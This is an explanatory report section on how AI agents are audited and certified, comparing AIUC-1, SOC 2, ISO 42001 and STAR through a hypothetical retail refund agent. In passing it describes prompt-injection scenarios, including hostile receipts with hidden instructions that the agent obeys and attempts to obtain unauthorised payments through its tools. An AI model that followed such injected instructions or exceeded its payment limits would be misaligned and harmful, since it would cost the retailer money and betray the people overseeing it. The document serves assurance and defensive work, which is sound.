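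A list of triggers only helps if someone notices the change. A supplier can alter its filters without telling the retailer, and attackers can develop new methods while the agent stays the same. For this reason, AIUC's triggers include incidents, near misses and changes in the threat environment. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines similarly include checking whether logs and monitoring prompt new audit work after serious incidents or control failures. Regular tests, such as the quarterly ones in AIUC-1, limit how long an unnoticed change can leave the evidence out of date.

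### How much of the chain to show

A reader who can see the whole chain from control to evidence to finding can check whether a finding of "met" is justified. The same information also shows attackers the control's exact limit, which tools the agent uses and which kinds of attack the auditor never tried. AIUC-1 recommends restricting access to adversarial test records and limiting what companies publish about a system's architecture and configuration. Evidence may also contain customers' details or a supplier's trade secrets.

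AIUC tailors the package to each recipient but bases every version on the same evidence. For the refund agent, the public could see the scope, dates and overall conclusion. An insurer or business partner could receive the full table under a confidentiality agreement. The retailer and the auditor could keep the text of successful attacks, the raw logs and customers' records, and let a regulator or second auditor inspect them.

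The table contains almost everything an insurer needs. The date, configuration, method, grade and result show whether a test is outdated or a finding relies on an interview, without showing an attacker how to write a hostile receipt. Withholding those columns protects the retailer's reputation more than its security. Secrecy is much easier to justify for a weakness that the retailer has not yet repaired. Between 9 and 14 September, the auditor could have told the insurer that the agent's account had one unnecessary permission without naming the voucher tool. Omitting the failure entirely would have misled the insurer about the risk it was covering.

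An insurer that sees only the table still has to trust that the evidence exists and matches its description. Publishing a hash of each evidence file with the report would help a little, because a later reviewer could confirm that nobody had replaced the file, though not that the file contained a good test.

A second auditor can check whether an audit's findings trace back to its evidence, on behalf of readers who may not see that evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect third parties to be able to trace an audit's conclusions to its records. Checking even a small sample of findings is useful. If six of an audit's 60 findings have broken chains, a second auditor who follows 10 at random has about a 68% chance of discovering at least one broken chain. The possibility of such a check gives the first auditor a reason to keep all 60 chains intact.

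## How current certifications of AI agents handle evidence

The retailer's insurer is more likely to receive a certificate than a table linking every control to its evidence. The retailer could choose among several certification schemes, which differ in what they cover.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Who oversees the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agentic system | An audit firm assesses the controls, and AIUC tests the agent | AIUC |
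| SOC 2 | The controls of a company that provides a service | An independent accountant | The accounting profession, through peer review |
| ISO 42001 | How a company manages all its AI | A certification body | Usually a national accreditation body |
| STAR, self-assessed level | A company's answers about its security controls | The company | No outside auditor |

AIUC-1 comes closest to an audit of the refund agent because it covers a particular agent and includes attacks on it.

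### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC attached the standard's July 2026 release to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The release has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | What one of them means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It must not show one customer another customer's order |
| Security | 10 | A filter must screen messages before they reach the model |
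| Safety | 12 | It must not stray into subjects such as medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | It must not invent a refund policy |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person must approve a change of model |
| Society | 2 | It must not help a customer plan a cyberattack |

Some requirements do not apply to every agent. AIUC decides which ones apply based on the agent's abilities, its architecture and where the company uses it. For instance, a requirement about secure patterns in generated code has little relevance to an agent that writes no code.

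The release divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays", and AIUC treats the "mays" as supplemental. AIUC also treats a few whole requirements as optional, including those on flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring AI risks and letting people intervene in real time.

Certification does not require some of the strongest evidence. Tamper-evident logs are optional, so a certified agent could have nothing better than the ordinary logs that Ghanem and Al-Bander put at grade 1. Human approval of sensitive actions is also optional, as is a full execution record that includes approvals. A certified company must log its agent's tool calls, which would give the auditor a list of refunds but not necessarily of approvals.

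AIUC asked the Board for more than its own standard requires. It urged regulators to favour execution records over an agent's explanations, and to expect firms to test whether staff can stop an agent. A lower minimum may make commercial sense, since a small company might never apply if every control were compulsory. An insurer should still ask which optional controls the retailer selected, because two agents with the same certificate can have very different supporting records.

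### Which controls a document can satisfy

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover adversarial inputs, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, company-defined risks, false statements by the AI, and tool calls. For most other requirements, the evidence comes mainly from the audit firm's review.

Sensiba, one of these firms, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. That is much better than reading policies, but in NIST's terms it is still examination. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, describes BSI's part of the work as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and controls.

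The wording of the July release gives a rough idea of how far documents can go.

| Requirement | What documents can satisfy | What a test of the refund agent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Record processing locations (E011) | Nearly all of it | Whether requests really go to those locations |
| Check AI suppliers (E006) | Nearly all of it | Little |
| Plan for security breaches (E001) | The plan and its owner | How long staff take to stop the agent |
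| Set an input data policy (A001) | The policy, but not the enforcement of deletion dates | Whether an expired customer record is really gone |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse (F002) | All of it, with the model developer's test results | Whether the deployed agent refuses dangerous requests |
| Control staff access (B007) | The rules and the quarterly reviews | Whether a former engineer can still change the $200 limit |
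| Keep customers' data apart (A005) | Only what the retailer tells customers | Whether the agent reveals someone else's order |
| Filter inputs (B005) | Only the filter's intended design | Whether a hostile message gets through |
| Restrict tool calls (D003) | Only the list of approved tools | Whether the payment tool refuses $201 |

AIUC's own tests should cover much of the last three rows, because they include prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. But even thousands of hostile prompts would never reveal a former engineer's access, because it concerns the retailer's staff and not the agent's behaviour. The audit firm might find the engineer's account in a list of users, if the list is complete.

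Similarly, the July release requires a breach plan with an owner, notification procedures and remediation measures, but does not require an exercise to test it. The Cloud Security Alliance compared its AI Controls Matrix with AIUC-1's previous release and listed incident-response testing among seven AI-specific controls found only in the matrix.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy controls in the Safety and Society domains. This is true of Society, where both requirements let a company "implement or document" guardrails and the only "should" item under each is a set of test results from the model's developer. The warning applies less to Safety, where three of the requirements call for quarterly outside tests.

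The retailer also influences what those tests cover. One of them targets the high-risk outputs listed in a risk taxonomy that the retailer writes. If the retailer leaves out promises of refunds that its policy doesn't allow, the tester doesn't have to look for them in that test. In the tool-call test, the tester would still try to obtain unauthorised payments.

The published requirements also don't set a pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate for certification. The company must record the scope and results of each test and fix what it finds. The reader has to rely on AIUC's judgement or ask for the threshold.

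### From gap assessment to certificate

Certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. AIUC first gathers policies, technical documents and testing procedures to find gaps, then helps the company close them. Next it tests the agent in production, which avoids the doubts about staging copies. The audit firm then judges whether the company conforms to the standard, and AIUC reviews the material before issuing the certificate.

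| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the criteria | AIUC, with advice from other organisations |
| Find gaps before the audit and help to close them | AIUC |
| Test the agent before certification and every quarter | AIUC |
| Audit the controls every year | A firm that the company chooses and AIUC accredits |
| Review the results and issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell insurance for certified agents | AIUC |

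Schellman emphasises that it only assesses the companies it audits and does not advise them, but AIUC does. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, writes that the objectivity of an AI developer's auditor "deserves scrutiny" if the auditor helped design the controls under review. By that standard, AIUC's tests deserve scrutiny too. If AIUC had helped the retailer build its receipt filter, it would know which hostile receipts the filter was built to catch and might unintentionally test those more thoroughly than others.

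Because the timetable is short, the first certificate is better evidence of how controls are designed than of how they operate over time. A control that the retailer repairs in the third week has at most five weeks of history by the eighth. HITRUST makes companies wait 90 days before an assessor can test a repaired control, but AIUC-1's July requirements contain no such rule.

Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but models change quickly. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so a retailer could adopt a model and drop it between two tests. AIUC-1 requires approval for a change of model and internal tests before deployment. Until the next quarterly test, the evidence about the new model comes from the retailer.

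The criteria also change every quarter. In early 2026 AIUC merged two requirements into others, so certificates from January and August may be based on different lists of requirements. A reader needs to know the versions of both the standard and the agent. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What a public certificate reveals

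KPMG (2026) announced on 27 August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, a platform KPMG built that uses AI agents to collect and organise a company's knowledge. KPMG mentions more than 900 technical tests in the announcement.

| What a reader needs | What the announcement gives |
|---|---|
| System | aIQ Capture, with no version or list of tools |
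| Kinds of test | False statements, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and "other scenarios" |
| Number of tests | More than 900 in total, with no breakdown |
| Results | None |
| Pass threshold | None |
| Audit firm | Not named |
| Test dates | None |

The 900 tests are weaker evidence than they appear. The 0.33% upper bound for 900 clean attempts would apply only if all the tests were independent and of one kind. If they were split evenly among the four named kinds, 225 would test prompt injection, and the bound for that kind would rise to 1.3%. If those 225 also came from 15 templates with 15 variants each, and the correlation between variants was 0.5, they would be worth about 28 independent tests, and the bound would be about 10%.

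These bounds apply only if every test passed, which KPMG does not claim. AIUC may well have found failures and retested after KPMG fixed them. That would be a normal and useful outcome, but readers cannot tell from the announcement whether it happened.

Companies count tests in different units, so their totals are hard to compare. Sensiba writes that an agent must face "thousands of adversarial prompts" before certification, while KPMG counts "technical tests". The anonymous reference page *AIUC-1* (ai-era.pages.dev) quotes a figure of more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios" for the software company UiPath. One test might include several prompts, or one scenario several tests, so UiPath's agent did not necessarily face harder testing than KPMG's.

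In its announcement, Fieldguide (2026), which sells an AI platform to audit firms, names Schellman as its auditor. It also states that the certification "validates" that its agents "operate safely" in demanding audit work. This is a stronger claim than AIUC, the certifier, makes, since AIUC does not treat certification as a guarantee of safety.

A press release gives less detail than an audit report, and customers may be able to get more under a confidentiality agreement. Still, KPMG could have published the version, the audit firm and the share of tests passed in each category without helping an attacker. An insurer that sees only the announcement knows that an assessment took place but has no basis yet for estimating a loss.

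### Who chooses, who pays and who insures

Zeltser's main objections concern incentives. The company that wants the certificate chooses which agent to submit and which tools, data and setting the audit covers. The retailer could certify an agent that answers questions about delivery times and leave out the refund agent. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but no rule requires this.

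According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, which gives the company even more discretion. AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board, but the July requirements still do not include one.

The company also chooses its audit firm. Zeltser points to SOC reports, where firms compete for repeat business and have damaged credibility by promising "fast and easy" work. All auditors paid by their clients face this pressure, but it is less common for one organization to hold several roles, as AIUC does. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

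AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes an insured loss. This argument has some force, since the credit rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. Its strength depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears.

Suppose AIUC makes a profit of $10,000 by certifying an agent, and a lax test raises the yearly chance of a $1 million claim by two percentage points. If AIUC bears the whole claim, lax testing costs it an average of $20,000 a year, which is more than the profit, so it has a financial reason to test carefully. If other insurers bear 90% of the claim, that cost falls to $2,000, well below the profit from certifying the agent.

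The argument does not work for certified companies that buy no insurance from AIUC, or for harms that a policy excludes. An insurer can also protect itself by certifying a weak agent and charging a higher premium, which does not protect a business partner who has seen only the certificate. Publishing insurance claims involving certified and uncertified agents would be the most convincing answer to the critics, once there are enough claims to compare.

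Even with perfect incentives, AIUC would still be the only tester in the scheme, so any kind of attack its tests miss would go untested for every certificate. AIUC acknowledged the general problem to the Board, warning that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". Letting a second organisation run some of the quarterly tests would reduce that risk and also answer part of the objection about roles.

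### Who accredits the auditors

AIUC accredits the firms that audit against AIUC-1. Zeltser says so and notes that no external accreditation body backs the scheme. Sensiba's announcements also support AIUC's role as accreditor. The firm first received provisional accreditation during a witness audit, which the accreditor observes, and expected full accreditation after completing that audit "to AIUC-1 standards". Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November.

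The position is easy to misread because many of the same firms hold outside accreditation for a different standard. ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands have all accredited BSI for ISO 42001, and BSI advertises this on the page where it sells AIUC-1 audits (BSI, 2026). BSI correctly states there that the accreditation is for ISO 42001, but a hurried buyer could easily conclude that ANAB also oversees its AIUC-1 work.

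Schellman became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others. A buyer should check the firm's status on the date of the audit, since a provisional auditor has not yet finished the audit it needs for full accreditation.

The ISO scheme separates these roles more clearly. Certification bodies audit companies against ISO 42001, and ISO 42006 sets requirements for those bodies. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability, financing and auditors' knowledge of AI. An accreditation body can check a certifier against these rules, and the certifier then checks the retailer.

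BSI says ISO 42006 responds to a shortage of qualified auditors. It adds that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and that AI developers provide many of these services, which raises doubts about independence. These doubts are reasonable, but BSI sells certification and helped write the standard, so it benefits from rules that exclude less qualified competitors.

Better oversight of the auditor does not mean that the auditor examines the refund agent more closely. Under ISO 42001, an accredited certifier might confirm that the retailer keeps a register of AI risks, assigns owners and reviews the register every year. But Sensiba, which audits against both standards, writes that ISO 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

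An AIUC-1 tool-call test is better evidence about the $200 limit than an ISO 42001 certificate, despite AIUC's conflicts of interest. The ISO certificate is more useful for judging whether the retailer will notice and manage the next risk. AIUC could keep its technical tests and let an outside body accredit audit firms, which would remove one of AIUC's roles without weakening the evidence.

### SOC 2 joined to AIUC-1

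The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC in October 2026. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to Desai of Schellman, it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests. Schellman sells both services, so Desai, who praises the combination, has a commercial interest in it.

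SOC 2 by itself covers a service company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For the retailer, this could include who may change the payment tool's code, how engineers approve changes and how quickly the company removes a former employee's access. Zeltser considers agent-specific risks such as prompt injection outside SOC 2's scope.

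Each part can reveal problems that the other misses. Suppose AIUC tests the refund agent on 1 February and 1 May. Both tests find the limit working because they miss the nine days in March when the check was off. An accountant who examines a whole year of configuration changes for a SOC 2 Type 2 report might find the outage. But the accountant could also find that every change was properly approved and never learn that the agent obeys hidden instructions in receipts.

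The benefit depends on whether both reports cover the same system. A SOC 2 report includes the company's description of its system, and the retailer might describe its online shop without mentioning the agent. The insurer would then have two favourable documents, but neither would cover the administrators who can change the agent's permissions. Before relying on both, the insurer should compare the SOC 2 description with the scope of the AIUC-1 certificate.

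The AICPA may soon change two sets of criteria used in SOC 2. It is consulting on an update to the Trust Services Criteria, against which accountants judge controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November, the AICPA also proposed an update to the criteria for system descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

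KPMG expects the new Trust Services Criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. It advises companies and auditors to consider AI that operates controls, monitors systems or helps develop software, as well as AI in the product itself. If the retailer used an AI model to approve changes to the payment tool, for example, a SOC 2 auditor would need evidence that the model's approvals were sound.

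Updated criteria will not help if the auditor follows a template. CertPro, a compliance firm, reports that the AICPA has warned against a one-size-fits-all approach to SOC 2 and wants accountants to fit their risk assessments and tests to each organisation. A template for software companies probably includes access reviews, backups and staff training. It will not include a limit on refunds per order unless someone adds one. Without it, the auditor could write "no exceptions noted" on every line and never test the agent's main risk.

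The AICPA also planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews of SOC 2 work from June 2026. In a peer review, accountants from outside the firm inspect a sample of its engagements. Expanding oversight is a sensible response to the kind of conduct that a whistleblower alleged at Delve, which Delve denies, because a reviewer who compares several reports can spot identical wording. Honest firms also reuse wording, so the reviewer still has to read the working papers to learn whether anyone performed the tests.

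### Self-assessment and the STAR registry

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes security guidance, runs a public registry called STAR. A company assesses itself at the first level, and a third party assesses it at the second. In a self-assessment, the retailer's answer that its payment tool limits refunds is asserted evidence, however detailed the questionnaire. Publishing the answer adds a little weight, because customers can later hold the retailer to it.

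The second level establishes who did the checking but not how they did it. For one control on audit management, the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for companies that build AI applications have the auditor read the audit charter to see whether it includes AI, then review planning documents and the list of areas covered. Documents are the right evidence for that control because it is about planning audits. For a control that limits refunds, reading documents would give the auditor only a description of the limit, not evidence that it is enforced.

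The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to the registry in June. This makes it easier for a buyer to confirm that a certificate exists, but the listing is not an independent endorsement of the standard, because the Alliance helped develop AIUC-1. The Alliance regards its AI Controls Matrix as a complement to AIUC-1. AIUC-1 leaves ordinary company security, such as the protection of buildings and employees' computers, largely to other frameworks. Those controls also affect an agent's security, since a thief with an engineer's unlocked laptop might be able to raise the $200 limit.

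### The White House accord

Governments have also begun to ask for outside checks. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Desai adds that internal teams are to deal with the risks they identify, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response.

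According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The order of these deadlines is awkward because auditors need criteria before they can reach a finding. Auditors who start in December can map systems and collect records, but for the first month they will have no common minimum standard for judging them. They could use the developer's own safety policy in the meantime, but that would make it easier for a developer with an undemanding policy to pass.

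The accord doesn't define assessors' qualifications or independence, so Desai warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a team to attack its models for six months, while the other might hire a firm to read its policies for two weeks. Desai also argues that assessments need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to judge controls and evidence.

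Desai wants each report to state its scope, limitations and material findings, and wants standards that smaller developers can afford to meet. An audit that only six companies can pay for would leave out most of the businesses that build agents on those companies' models.

The accord's commitments apply to AI developers, so they place no duty on the retailer. Better audits of its model supplier could still help, for instance by confirming that the supplier tells customers when it changes a filter or routes requests to an older model. The retailer would then know when its hostile-receipt tests were out of date, but it would still have to pay someone to rerun them.
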